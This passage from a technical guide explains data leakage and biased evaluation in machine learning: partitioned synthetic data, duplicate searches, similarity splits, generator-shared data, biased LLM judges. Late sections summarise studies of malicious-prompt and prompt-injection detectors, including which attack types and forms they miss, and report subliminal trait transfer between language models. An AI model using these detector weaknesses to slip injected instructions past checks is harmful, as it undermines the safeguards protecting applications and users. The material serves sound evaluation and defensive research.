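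The solution is to divide the source material before generating any examples from it. Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026) did this in *Narrow Decision Models* for a model that reads court communications and makes decisions such as which office should handle each one and how urgent it is. Most of the training data is synthetic. They sorted themes, vocabulary, text templates, phrases that carry evidence (such as the wording of an injunction) and fictitious organisations into four partitions, for training, validation, selection and testing. No partition contains an item from another, or a paraphrase of one. The selection partition is for choosing the thresholds below which the model declines to answer, so that the test data isn't used for this choice.

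For each document, the program first draws a specification, such as the destination office, the type of legal act and the deadline. Fixed rules compute the labels from the specification, and the program then writes the text using parts from a single partition. Memorising the training phrases therefore doesn't help a model on the other three partitions. In *Conversational Lexicography*, by contrast, training and test questions share their templates, so the scores measure how well a model handles new words in familiar sentences.

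Strict partitioning also carries a risk, because a new phrase may not match its label. Antunes and colleagues guard against this by training a classifier on the training partition, checking whether it recognises the type of act in every template of the other partitions, and rewriting the templates it gets wrong. This should catch mislabelled templates, but it probably also removes some that are correct but unusual, which would make the test easier than real documents. Having a person review the rejected templates would avoid that.

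They also check for shortcuts by requiring that a classifier given only surface features, such as document length, predict the label no better than chance. Even with a perfect partition, such a shortcut could appear in all four parts, because the same program generates them.

### When linked groups merge into one

Partitioning works for templates because the developer controls how the parts combine. In existing data, examples may be related in several ways at once, and it may be impossible to keep all related examples on the same side of the split.

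Grynets and colleagues ran into this when they repaired their split. Their dataset pairs 1,833 Oracle snippets with examples from the PostgreSQL documentation, which serve as the reference answers. Many snippets share a reference, so there are only 664 different references. Under the original split, 72% of the test snippets had a reference that also occurred in training. They tried grouping by both reference, to remove that overlap, and documentation family, to keep related topics together. This put 1,754 of the 1,833 pairs, or 96%, in a single group.

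The links formed chains, as the mixup blends did. When snippets from two families share a reference, the two families merge into one group, and their other references bring in more families. The developer could still train on the giant group and test on the remaining 79 pairs, but that test set would be small and consist entirely of unusual cases. It therefore helps to compute the groups and check the size of the largest one before choosing a split.

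Grynets and colleagues grouped the pairs by reference alone. This gave 664 groups, the largest with 51 pairs, and a normal division into 1,097 training, 362 validation and 374 test pairs. No reference crosses the split any more, but 88 of the 113 families in the test set still do. Grouping by reference seems right, because the reference contains the answer and the family only indicates the topic. The new split also changed the conclusion. On the original split, giving the agent a memory of earlier translations raised its score by 0.015, where the score measures agreement with the reference from 0 to 1. On the new split the gain was 0.005, with an interval from −0.003 to 0.017. A program that copied the reference of the most similar training snippet beat every version of the agent on the old split, but not on the new one.

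A second option is to drop the examples that create the links. In the earlier graph of bird photographs, mixup had joined B, C and D through the blends bc and cd. To hold out B, the developer can discard b1 and bc and keep C, cd and D for training. This suits synthetic examples, which are easy to replace, and it is in effect what Eslamloo and Roy did. Dropping real examples can remove much of the data. Before Grynets and colleagues rebuilt the split, they rescored the agent on only the test snippets whose references did not occur in training. The gain from memory fell to 0.002, but only 103 of the 367 test snippets were left.

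The third option is to accept the remaining overlap, measure it and report it. Nushra and colleagues did this for their symptom profiles, because two profiles can be nearly identical even when neither derives from the other. Over the ten splits, 91% of the held-out profiles differed from some training profile in at most one symptom. Fourteen of the 1,160 were identical to a training profile. A search for duplicate rows can miss such matches because the same symptoms may appear under two diseases. Nushra and colleagues then built a harder test by removing every training profile within one symptom of a held-out profile of the same disease.

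| Model | Accuracy, standard split | Accuracy, near matches removed |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 97.5% | 94.5% |
| Logistic regression | 97.4% | 93.2% |
| XGBoost | 95.5% | 87.3% |
| LightGBM (another tree method) | 95.3% | 87.4% |
| Copying the disease of the most similar training profile | 95.2% | 86.8% |

All five methods perform similarly on the standard split. On the harder test, the two tree methods do barely better than copying, and the first two methods are clearly ahead. Part of the drop comes from having less training data, because the harder test also removed nearly 100 of the 609 training profiles. Which column is closer to the accuracy in use depends on how closely future cases resemble the stored profiles. We can't tell that from the dataset, because its profiles describe diseases, not individual patients.

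## Finding related examples when their origin was not recorded

A developer can split a dataset by seed only if someone recorded which seed each example came from, and many public datasets are already augmented and include no such record. The usual substitute is to search for similar examples and treat similarity as evidence of a common origin. This method can miss related examples and wrongly link unrelated ones. A pixel-by-pixel comparison may show almost nothing in common between a kingfisher photograph and its mirror image, while two photographers working independently can take nearly the same picture.

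Documentation sometimes shows that datasets share examples before any search is done. Kirchhoff, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset Collections*, traced how public collections of 3D medical scans reuse one another. For example, a set of liver scans called LiTS is part of both AbdomenCT-1K and CT-ORG, and AbdomenAtlas 1.1 includes both of those collections. Anyone who trains on one of these collections and tests on another is partly testing on training scans. Kirchhoff and colleagues also searched 565,000 scans from 1,034 public datasets and found 118,000 duplicate pairs, which involved 65,000 scans. They call this a lower bound because their search method cannot detect every duplicate.

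### Four ways to search

| Method | Finds | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact hash | Identical files or pixels | Any change, even saving a JPEG again | Practically none |
| Perceptual hash | Resized, recompressed or lightly watermarked copies | Mirrored, rotated and heavily cropped copies | Pictures with the same layout |
| Shared word sequences | Copied passages, filled templates | Paraphrases, translations | Texts with the same stock phrases |
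| Nearest neighbours among embeddings | Many crops, flips and colour changes; some reworded text | Copies that the network places far apart | Different things of the same kind |

An exact hash is a short code that a program computes from a file's contents. Identical contents always give the same code and different contents practically never do, so the program can find copies by looking for repeated codes. Hashing the pixel values works better than hashing the whole file, because two copies of one image may carry different dates or patient numbers. *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification* (2026) did this for 3,064 brain scans and found no repeats. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (Vangala, Guda and colleagues, 2026) audited three public collections of brain scans and found that in one, 22.3% of the test images were byte-for-byte copies of training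 images. Exact matches are certain, so their rate is a lower limit on the leakage rate.

A perceptual hash is a code that changes only slightly when the picture changes slightly. *MONET* (2026), a large collection of captioned images, uses a common version that converts the picture to grey, shrinks it to 32 × 32 pixels and applies a discrete cosine transform, which describes the picture as a sum of wave patterns from coarse to fine. It keeps the 64 coarsest patterns and writes 1 for each whose strength is above the median and 0 for the rest. The Hamming distance between two hashes is the number of bits in which they differ. In MONET, pairs up to 2 bits apart differed only in compression or a few pixels, and pairs up to 4 bits apart could also differ slightly in resolution or colour. At larger distances, unrelated pictures with a similar layout began to match.

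This hash should find the brightened copy in the bird folder, since uniform brightening hardly changes the relative strength of the patterns. It would probably miss the mirrored and rotated copies, and the cropped one too if the crop removed much of the image. A developer who suspects mirroring can also hash the mirror image of every file and compare both codes.

For text, the usual equivalent is to look for shared n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive words. A text of 20 words contains 13 eight-word sequences, and changing the 7th and 14th words alters all of them, so a search for eight-word matches finds nothing. But 12 of the text's 18 three-word sequences stay the same. Searching for shorter sequences catches more edited copies but also matches unrelated texts, and searches for sequences of any length can miss a thorough paraphrase.

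Comparing every pair of examples becomes slow as a dataset grows, because n examples form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Dalton, Pargi and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *PhreshPhish* with fraudulent web pages, many of which criminals build from the same ready-made kits. They used locality-sensitive hashing, which tends to give similar items the same code, so a program needs to compare only items whose codes match. They then removed every test page that was too similar to a training page.

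An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from an example. The network's training tends to give similar examples similar embeddings. The developer computes an embedding for every example and finds each held-out example's nearest neighbours in the training set, usually by cosine similarity. This works where perceptual hashing fails, such as on scanned documents. For *RVL-CDIP*, a collection of such scans, *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) took the ten nearest training documents for each test document as candidates, then compared the page images and the recognised text. The second comparison is necessary because two different letters on the same letterhead can have very similar embeddings.

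*Pixelis* (2026) combines the methods, starting with the one that needs the least computation. It removes any pair of images whose perceptual hashes differ in at most 8 bits, then looks for further matches with embeddings. It keeps pairs that match only because they share a background.

### Setting a threshold by checking pairs

All these methods except exact hashing need a threshold, and a default value can fail badly. Vangala and colleagues tried a 64-bit perceptual hash, with a commonly used limit of 5 differing bits, on a set of chest X-rays in which stricter checks had found no duplicates. The hash flagged 93% of the test images as copies of training images, because all chest X-rays have much the same layout.

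They replaced the hash with a direct correlation between images shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels, where 1 means identical apart from brightness and contrast. Even then, the typical brain scan had a correlation of 0.919 with its closest training image, and the typical chest X-ray 0.900. But only the brain scans had a separate cluster of matches close to 1. A threshold of 0.98 flagged 460 of the 1,600 test scans and a threshold of 0.995 still flagged 432, so the exact threshold made little difference.

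Often there is no such gap, and somebody has to look at pairs. The most informative sample includes pairs from several levels of similarity, not just the closest ones. Suppose a developer sorts the pairs in a folder by Hamming distance and checks 100 random pairs in each band, with these invented results:

| Bits that differ | Pairs in the band | Related pairs among 100 checked | Estimated related pairs |
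|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 4,000 | 100 | 4,000 |
| 3–4 | 1,500 | 96 | 1,440 |
| 5–6 | 1,000 | 70 | 700 |
| 7–8 | 5,000 | 8 | 400 |
| 9–10 | 40,000 | 0 | 0 |

A limit of 6 bits finds about 6,140 related pairs, with 360 false alarms. Raising it to 8 would find about 400 more related pairs but add 4,600 false alarms. The band in the last row could still contain many related pairs, even though its sample contained none. If 3% of its 40,000 pairs were related, there would be 1,200 of them, and a sample of 100 would still miss them all about one time in twenty. The bands with the most pairs therefore need the largest samples.

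The right threshold also depends on how the developer will use the matches. When splitting data, a false match usually does little harm, since it only keeps two unrelated examples on the same side, whereas a missed pair can cause leakage. A loose threshold is therefore better, at least until false matches start to join large groups. Someone who wants to prove that a published benchmark leaks needs a strict threshold, and *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) chose strict ones for this reason. A similarity threshold of 0.98 found every identical image but only 8% of altered copies, and 0.95 found 16% of altered copies. False matches were very rare, at most about 2 in 10 million pairs at 0.95, but even that rate could produce about a thousand in a set of 100,000 images.

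Checking pairs near the threshold can't reveal copies that the measure places far apart, such as mirror images under a perceptual hash. To estimate how many such copies a search misses, the developer can make altered copies of some known images, add them to the data and count how many the search finds. In *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification*, a loose search picked out 33,432 candidates from 4.69 million pairs, and closer comparison found no near-identical scans from different patients. The paper doesn't report what share of altered copies the search would have caught.

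Some related examples look too different for any duplicate search to find. Vangala and colleagues matched the scans in the largest of their three collections to an earlier release that recorded patient numbers. Among the test images they could trace, 95.5% came from a patient who also had a scan in the training set, although most were not near-copies of any training image. Removing the 460 near-copies from the test set changed balanced accuracy by less than a point on average across nine kinds of network. That small change is weak evidence that the benchmark was sound, because most of the remaining test images probably still came from patients with scans in the training set.

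### E-Waste-Bench

Lobandi, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *E-Waste-Bench*, had to handle most of these problems together. They were building a dataset of photographs of data-centre hardware, such as hard drives and power supplies, for systems that sort retired equipment. They first audited nine public collections of electronic-waste images and found that 36,504 of the 87,830 images (42%) were exact or augmented copies of others in the same collection. In the largest collection, 25,480 of 29,120 files were copies. The remaining 3,640 originals are exactly one-eighth of the files, so the collection's makers probably saved seven altered versions of each photograph.

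After removing exact duplicates, Lobandi and colleagues also found that 49% of the remaining images had a near-duplicate in another collection. Nearly all of these images were in three collections that were versions or re-uploads of one another. Training on one of the three and testing on another would look like an independent test but largely reuse the same photographs.

They added images from the web, which brought the total to 762,129 after removing exact duplicates, and grouped near-duplicates with a 64-bit perceptual hash. They first put all images linked by a chain of matches into one group, but this merged 76,558 product photographs with white backgrounds. Matching images could differ by up to 6 bits, so a chain of five matches can join images that differ in 30 bits, close to the average of about 32 for unrelated images.

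The final version has no chains. The program goes through the images in order, with originals before augmented copies and larger images before smaller ones. Each image without a group becomes the centre of a new one, which takes in every ungrouped image whose hash is within 6 bits of the centre's. Augmented copies from the public collections join their source image's group, up to a limit of 500 images, so matching them doesn't depend on the hash. This produced 389,169 groups, of which 70% contained a single image and the largest contained 943. Splitting the images at random would have left 75% of test images with a member of their group in training, while splitting by group leaves none.

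That zero refers only to the groups. Two images that are 6 and 8 bits from the same centre may differ from each other in only 2 bits, yet the second goes into another group and can end up on the other side of the split. The hash also can't link photographs of the same item taken from different angles. When Lobandi and colleagues removed every training image that came from the same web page as a test image, accuracy fell by 0.7 points. Leakage that the groups missed may explain some of that drop, but the training set also became smaller and they ran the test only once.

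Lobandi and colleagues then measured how the near-duplicates affected accuracy. A model that reads both images and text had labelled the training images. The test images had labels from both people and that model, so they could score one classifier against each set. They put the withheld near-duplicates back into the training set, which raised the leakage rate from zero to 37%. Accuracy rose by 3.0 points when measured against the model's labels, but by less than 0.1 points against the human labels.

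The difference arises because near-duplicates tend to share the labelling model's mistakes, as the copies of the mislabelled kingfisher did. A classifier that memorises such a mistake and repeats it on the test photograph is right by the model-made label and wrong by the human one. These mistakes were common, since the model's labels matched the human ones on only 66% of the test images. Under human labels, the correct answers that the classifier gained by memorising correct labels seem to have roughly balanced those it lost by memorising wrong ones. Consistent with this, its accuracy rose from 65.9% to 66.3% on images where the labelling sources had agreed and fell from 58.9% to 57.5% where they had disagreed. These changes are small and come from a single training run with the duplicates.

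Lobandi and colleagues conclude that group splits matter most when a model has made the test labels. Leakage can still inflate scores when the test labels are human. The training labels in this experiment were still model-made and often wrong. Had they been correct, memorising a near-duplicate would have raised the score against the human labels too, as happened with the duplicates in CIFAR-100. Most augmented datasets are closer to the 3.0-point case, because a copy inherits its seed's label, right or wrong.

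The 3.0-point gain probably also understates the effect of a random split. If the whole gain came from the 37% of test images with a near-duplicate in training, the score on those images rose by about 8 points. If 75% of test images had a near-duplicate in training, the same effect would add about 6 points to the overall score.

Lobandi and colleagues excluded near-duplicates of test images from the training set but kept the other near-duplicates. Reducing each group of near-duplicates in the training set to one image lowered accuracy by 1.1 points, so grouping near-duplicates was better than deleting them.

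### Splitting by degree of similarity

With molecules and proteins, there is often no clear line between a copy and a new example. Chemists make long series of variants on one promising compound, and many proteins descend from a common ancestor. Joeres, Blumenthal and Kalinina (2025), in *Data splitting to avoid information leakage with DataSAIL*, therefore treat relatedness as a matter of degree. Their program, DataSAIL, looks for the split π that minimises

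L(π) = Σ sim(x, x′), summed over all pairs x, x′ that π puts in different parts

where sim is a measure of similarity that the user chooses. Without further conditions, the best answer would be to put everything into the training set. DataSAIL therefore requires each part to be close to a requested size, such as 80%, 10% and 10%, and can also require each part to have similar proportions of every class.

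Joeres and colleagues proved that this problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case exactly in a practical time. DataSAIL finds an approximate solution by grouping the examples into a fixed number of clusters, then using integer linear programming, a standard technique for optimising yes-or-no choices, to assign whole clusters to the parts of the split. In a test on toxicity data, about 50 clusters gave good splits, and using more than 150 brought no improvement.

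Some data consist of pairs, such as a drug and the protein it binds to. DataSAIL can split both the drugs and the proteins into training and test sets, discarding any pair whose drug and protein fall in different sets. All the models that Joeres and colleagues tried did much worse on this split than on any other, so the models had evidently relied on having seen similar drugs or proteins in training.

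A low L doesn't guarantee that no close relatives cross the split. One pair with a similarity of 0.99 adds less to L than a hundred pairs with a similarity of 0.01 each, so the program will separate the near-identical pair if the alternative is separating the hundred. Other methods cap the similarity of any single pair across the split. In *Addendum*, Joeres, Blumenthal and Kalinina (2026) compared DataSAIL with splits published by the makers of several datasets, including some splits with such caps. DataSAIL had a lower L on all 14 datasets of a chemistry collection called MoleculeNet and on three of four others. The exception was PINDER, a set of interacting proteins, whose own split scored 0.0068 against DataSAIL's 0.0140. The comparison favours DataSAIL because L is the quantity it minimises, and a split with a higher L could still have fewer near-identical pairs across it.

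*Refnd*, the program behind the peptide comparison earlier, uses a cap. It draws a graph with a line between any two examples closer than a threshold and keeps each connected group on one side of the split. It doesn't compare every pair, so it scales better to large datasets. Chains can join most of the data into one group here too, so the program can divide a large group into densely connected communities. Some lines then cross the split, and the program removes every training example that has a line to a test example. In the peptide experiment, where the threshold was 50% identical sequence, this removed about a fifth of the 11,059 peptides, leaving about 8,900.

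All these programs depend on the similarity measure, and *On the limitations of molecular representations* (Blake, Deane and Imrie, 2026) found a serious fault in a common one. Chemists often describe a molecule by its ECFP4 fingerprint, a list of bits that mark which small substructures it contains. They compare two fingerprints by Tanimoto similarity, the number of bits set in both divided by the number set in at least one. The most popular clustering method, the Butina algorithm, repeatedly takes the molecule with the most ungrouped neighbours within a threshold and makes it the centre of a cluster, much as the E-Waste-Bench program does with images.

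Blake and colleagues clustered about 20,000 molecules this way and checked the result with a slower measure that counts how many bonds one would have to delete to make two molecules match. At a similarity threshold of 0.4, more than 300 pairs of clusters contained nearly identical molecules. In one case, two molecules that are plainly variants of each other had a Tanimoto similarity of only 0.276. If a developer puts two such clusters on different sides of a split, closely related molecules end up on both sides. Checking the finished split requires a different measure, because the same fingerprints would not reveal the problem. Blake and colleagues expect DataSAIL and other programs to have the same fault when they use these fingerprints, but did not test this.

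### How different the two sides should be

A developer can choose how hard to make a split. *Splytters* (Larson and Shah, 2026) offers 31 ways of splitting a dataset by its embeddings. Some make the test set as different from the training set as possible, some make it as similar as possible, and others match the two sets. On a dataset of questions labelled by type, a simple classifier's balanced accuracy was 87.2% with a random split and 36.1 points lower with the hardest split. The whole drop shouldn't be attributed to leakage in the random split, because the hardest split deliberately tests on questions unlike those in training.

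A dissimilar test set isn't always harder, either. The same method split a set of film-review sentences so sharply that a second classifier could tell training from test sentences almost perfectly, yet the original classifier's accuracy did not fall. The two sides differed mainly in sentence length, which mattered little for the task.

The main objection to such splits is that they can make a good model look bad. Joeres and colleagues warn that DataSAIL gives "overly pessimistic results" if future cases will resemble the training data. Tan and Grellois (2026), in *Enhancing Automated Machine Learning via Homogeneous Train—Test Splitting Methods*, argue that the training and test sets should be as alike as possible. They compared six ways of splitting 15 public datasets. One of them, the Kennard–Stone method, chooses training examples that lie as far apart as possible and leaves the rest for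 testing. Their results show that a very uneven split can make the score too low or too high. On a set of brain recordings, Kennard–Stone gave an F1 score of 0.70, compared with about 0.96 for a random split, but on a set of heart-failure records it gave 0.89, compared with 0.76.

Their remedy is to swap examples between the two sides until the overall distributions match. This makes the test set representative, but it doesn't make it independent. The two sides of the shuffled bird folder also had nearly the same distribution, even though they weren't independent. The brain data, for example, are successive readings from one continuous recording of about two minutes, so a random split puts neighbouring moments on both sides. The score of 0.96 may be the more misleading of the two for anyone who wants to use the model on a new recording.

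The split should match the intended use, which is the condition Rabinowicz and Rosset stated for cross-validation. *Refnd* recommends that the developer collect a sample of the cases the model will handle in use, measure how far each is from its nearest training example, and set the threshold so that the test examples have a similar spread of distances. By this standard, *PhreshPhish* may be too strict for some purposes, because a real filter will also receive new fraudulent pages built from the same kits as pages in its training data.

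When nobody knows how much future cases will differ from the training set, the developer can report the score separately for held-out examples at different distances from it. In a random split of the peptide data, the neural network's predictions had a correlation of 0.729 with the measured strengths for the 1,494 test peptides that were at least 80% identical to a training peptide. For the 231 that were at most 50% identical to any training peptide, the correlation was 0.498.

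## When one generator writes both the training and the validation data

Splitting by seed or by similarity isn't enough when a single model or recipe produced every example. Suppose a developer without bird photographs writes 1,000 different prompts, makes one picture from each with an image generator, and uses 800 pictures for training and 200 for validation. No prompt or picture appears in both sets. But if the generator tends to put kingfishers in front of a blurred green background, both sets will share that pattern, and a classifier that relies on the background will score well on the validation pictures. If the generator never produces a kingfisher half hidden by reeds, neither set contains one, so the score doesn't measure how the classifier performs on such pictures.

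### Dependence and the wrong distribution

The score from such a validation set can be too high for two reasons, which need different remedies. Let P be the distribution of real cases, and Q the distribution of examples that the generator would produce from new prompts of the same kind. For a trained model f, the amount by which the validation set understates the real error is

R_P(f) − E[validation error] = [R_P(f) − R_Q(f)] + [R_Q(f) − E[validation error]]

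The first bracket is the effect of the wrong distribution, which is positive when generated examples are easier for the model than real ones. The second is the effect of dependence, which is positive when held-out examples share prompts or other seeds with training examples. In an invented example, a classifier gets 98% of held-out generated pictures right, 94% of generated pictures from new prompts, and 70% of real photographs. Dependence accounts for 4 points of the overestimate and the wrong distribution for 24. Splitting by prompt would remove only the 4 points due to dependence, and a larger validation set would not remove either effect.

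The thousand generated birds have only the second problem, the wrong distribution. For a fixed generator, pictures made from separate prompts and random seeds are independent draws from Q, so the held-out error is a fair estimate of R_Q. Apicella and colleagues distinguish leakage from biased evaluation, and this problem is biased evaluation.

### Held-out images from the same generator

The wrong distribution alone can cause a very large error. In February 2026, Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026), in *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, tested 13 image generators released between 2022 and 2025. For each one, they generated 500 images for each of 200 ImageNet classes, trained a ResNet-50 network on them, and scored it on held-out images from the same generator and on real photographs. These are five of the results:

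| Generator | Accuracy on its own held-out images | Accuracy on real photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022) | 79.6% | 45.5% |
| SDXL Turbo (2023) | 99.2% | 10.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 (2024) | 92.6% | 39.4% |
| Flux-dev (2024) | 95.5% | 19.3% |
| Qwen-Image (2025) | 97.9% | 9.9% |

The same network trained on real photographs got 73.0% of the real test images right. For every generator, the score was 21 to 89 points higher on generated images than on real ones. The three generators with the highest scores on their own images had the three lowest scores on real photographs, so a developer who chose a generator by its held-out score would have picked one of those three.

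In this experiment the prompt was only the class name, so all the goldfish images in both sets came from one prompt. Q here consists of images made from that prompt, and the held-out images are a fair sample of it, so almost all of the gap comes from the first bracket. The shared prompt would cause dependence if the goal were to predict accuracy on other prompts.

Adamkiewicz and colleagues rule out poor training as the cause, since the networks did so well on generated images. They conclude that the generated classes are too easy to tell apart. A network trained on real photographs also recognised the generated images fairly well, so the individual pictures were realistic enough, but as a set they lacked variety. Many of the weaker generators produced images that clustered around a few typical photographs and missed much of the real variation. The newer generators often put the object in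 the centre of a blurred or plain background. Prompts that described real photographs in detail improved both variety and accuracy on real images, but fine texture remained a weakness.

In *GenSyn10*, Khan, Anwar and Hassan (2026) used three recent generators to make 60,000 small images in the same ten classes as CIFAR-10. They then took 17 networks trained on the real CIFAR-10 images and trained them further on the generated ones. ResNet-50's accuracy on generated test images rose from 84.7% to 98.7%, while its accuracy on real images fell from 93.7% to 52.0%. A developer who validated only on generated images would have seen the 14-point gain but not the loss of almost 42 points on real images.

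A vision transformer, ViT-Base/16, went through the same procedure and kept its accuracy on real images, at 95.1%. The two networks scored almost the same on the generated test set. Sixteen of the 17 networks scored above 98.5% on it, although their accuracy on real images ranged from 52.0% to 95.1%.

The high scores on generated images may also be partly due to dependence between the training and test sets. Khan and colleagues used each of 10,000 prompts twice with each of three generators, making six images per prompt, then merged all the images and put five sixths of them in the training set. They do not describe grouping images by prompt. If they split the images without regard to prompt, the chance that a test image had at least one other image from the same prompt in the training set was 1 − (1/6)⁵, or about 99.99%.

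### Withholding a generator

A developer can get some idea of how much a model relies on patterns specific to one generator by testing it on another's output. Khan and colleagues trained 17 detectors, which are classifiers that tell real images from generated ones, on CIFAR-10 photographs and GenSyn10 images. They then replaced the generated test images with images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, which had contributed nothing to the training set, and kept the prompt templates, image size and processing the same. Accuracy fell by 3.8 to 18.2 percentage points from its original range of 97.3% to 99.9%.

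These figures understate the effect. Half the test set was real photographs, which were the same in both tests, so only the generated half could cause a change. The detector whose accuracy fell most went from recognising 94.7% of generated images to 58.4%, and the one whose accuracy fell least went from 99.9% to 92.3%.

The detectors could still distinguish the two kinds of image, however. Their AUC on the new generator's images was at least 0.98, so they nearly always scored a generated image higher than a real one. The cutoff between "real" and "generated" was wrong for the new generator. Correcting the cutoff is easier than repairing a detector that can't rank the images, but it requires examples from the new generator.

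Because so much else stayed fixed, the drop mostly reflects the change in distribution. The test used only one withheld generator, and another might have given a different result.

To measure dependence as well, a developer can withhold prompts and generators separately, which gives four scores:

| | Generator used in training | Generator withheld |
|---|---|---|
| **Prompts used in training** | A | B |
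| **New prompts** | C | D |

The difference A − C estimates the effect of sharing prompts, and C − D estimates the effect of changing the generator. Neither measures the error on real cases. Two image generators may produce the same patterns that no camera does, so a model that does well on images from both may still fail on photographs.

### Withholding a dataset

Collections of text also have recurring patterns. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) studied classifiers that flag malicious prompts, which are inputs that try to misuse a language model or divert it from its task. The classifiers read the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a prompt. Fomin combined 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, merged two that were closely related, and compared ordinary five-fold cross-validation with leave-one-dataset-out testing, which trains on all the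 datasets but one, tests on the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset.

With activations from Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC was 0.996 under cross-validation and 0.912 when each dataset was withheld in turn. Across four language models, the gap between these two measures ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points. The AUC on a conventional held-out test set was 0.997 and did not reveal this gap, because the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts.

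One likely reason is that the classifiers could rely partly on recognizing the dataset instead of the threat. Eleven of the 17 datasets contain only malicious or only harmless prompts, so anything that reveals the source also reveals the label. A separate classifier that Fomin trained to identify the source was right 96.6% of the time. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the average gap was still 12.5 points on five datasets that contain both kinds of prompt.

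The experiment doesn't separate the effect of dependence between prompts from the effect of a change in distribution. Withholding a whole dataset removes prompts built from the same template, but it also removes the dataset's style, topics and labelling rules. Splitting each dataset so that related prompts stay on the same side would show how much of the gap comes from templates alone.

The pooled AUC may also exaggerate the gap somewhat. It puts scores from 17 different classifiers into a single ranking, and Fomin found that the best cutoff varied widely between them. A classifier could rank its own test prompts well and still lower the pooled figure because its scores ran higher or lower than the others'. The accuracy on individual datasets avoids this problem, although it still depends on a fixed cutoff. On six datasets with official test sets, it was 1 to 25 points lower when the dataset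 was withheld. (The two figures for each dataset come from different samples of its prompts.)

Fomin warns that leave-one-dataset-out testing understates the gap in real use when the datasets were made by similar methods. If the withheld datasets are unlike anything users will send, the test can either overstate or understate that gap.

### Withholding a category

The results in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (Akhi, 2026) come closer to separating the two faults. Prompt injection inserts instructions meant to override the ones an application gave its language model. Akhi generated 5,441 harmless and malicious prompts from templates and trained a classifier to tell them apart. On a random split, the classifier labeled every test prompt correctly, but 70.1% of those prompts began with the same 50 characters as a training prompt.

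For a stricter test, Akhi used new documents, new wording and three types of attack absent from training. Accuracy fell to 75.5%, compared with the 66.0% that calling every prompt malicious would have scored.

About 22 points of the 25-point fall in accuracy came from the attack types withheld from training. The other 3 came from new wording, and some of those probably reflect dependence in the random split. In a repeat of the experiment with an accuracy of 75.3%, the classifier made about 303 errors on 1,229 test prompts. About 269 were missed attacks of the withheld types, and the other 35 or so were errors on harmless prompts of a familiar kind in new wording. The classifier caught every attack of the types it had trained on, even though their wording was new.

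That division depends on the mix of prompts Akhi chose, since attacks of the withheld types made up 40% of the test set. The 75.5% therefore measures how well the classifier performs when many attacks are of types absent from its training data, and isn't a forecast of its accuracy in use.

In the same study, an omission affected both sides of the split. Akhi added 24 examples of the two largest withheld types to the training set, and accuracy on the remaining test prompts rose from 66.7% to 96.5%. But all the training and test prompts written in those unusual forms were malicious, because the recipe had never produced a harmless one. When Akhi wrote harmless prompts in those forms, the share that the classifier correctly let through fell from 92.0% to 9.3% for one form and from 76.7% to 35.3% for the other. The classifier had learned to flag the form, and no split of the original data could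 have revealed this.

### When the judge is related to the generator

A shared model can also distort a score through the marking. Developers often use a language model as a judge to compare answers to open-ended questions. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) showed that a judge can favour models trained on its own output or that of a related model. This bias inflates the score even when the test questions are new and representative, because it affects how the answers are scored.

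They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer the same 30,000 prompts, and trained a separate "student" model on each set of answers. The three models then judged the students against one another on two public sets of questions. To measure favouritism, let WR(i, j) be the share of comparisons that student i wins when model j is the judge, where student i learned from model i. The excess for student i is

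[WR(i, i) − average of WR(i, i) and WR(i, j)] / average of WR(i, i) and WR(i, j)

and the preference leakage score is the mean of the excesses for the two students in a pair. If each judge gives its own student 60% of the wins and the other student 40%, each excess is (60 − 50)/50, so the score is 20%.

Among students based on Mistral-7B, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. Students based on a larger model, Qwen-2.5-14B, showed the same pattern. The score measures disagreement between two judges, so a result near zero doesn't prove that GPT-4o and Llama are fair. If both rate the same style highly, they could favour each other's students equally and still score zero.

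For the pair with GPT-4o and Gemini, the effect weakened as the judge became less closely related to the generator:

| Relation between generator and judge | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Generator trained on the judge's output | 19.3–22.3% |
| Different models from the same series | 8.9% |
| Different series from the same company | 2.8% |

The judges in the last row, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, were also older and weaker, so less consistent judging may account for part of the drop.

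Much of the preference seems to come from style. Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the students' answers while keeping the content. For GPT-4o and Gemini, removing the original style reduced the score from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing the formatting reduced it to 9.8%. The judges couldn't reliably recognise their own students' answers when asked, so asking a judge whether it is biased doesn't guard against bias. The judges showed the least favouritism on questions with a definite answer, such as mathematics problems.

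The E-Waste-Bench experiment found a related effect with labels, where near-duplicates raised accuracy noticeably only when a model had labelled the test images. In both cases, test scores are higher for agreeing with a model that also shaped the training data. A developer can reduce the problem by choosing a judge from an unrelated model family or by checking a sample of the judge's decisions against human ones. In a test on human-labelled comparisons, a method that adjusts the judge's scores using a separate set of examples reduced the measured bias from 17.8 to 7.3.

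### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In the cases so far, someone could in principle see what the training and validation data share. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described an effect with no visible link, which they called subliminal learning. They told a language model that it loved a certain animal and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything besides numbers and separators, then trained a second model on the rest. The second model named that animal as its favourite more often than it had before this training.

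In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect in two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 4B, but not in Llama 3.1. The effect depended on LoRA, a method that leaves a model's original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of additions to them. It was weak when the additions were very small or very large, and it disappeared when the researchers trained all the model's parameters.

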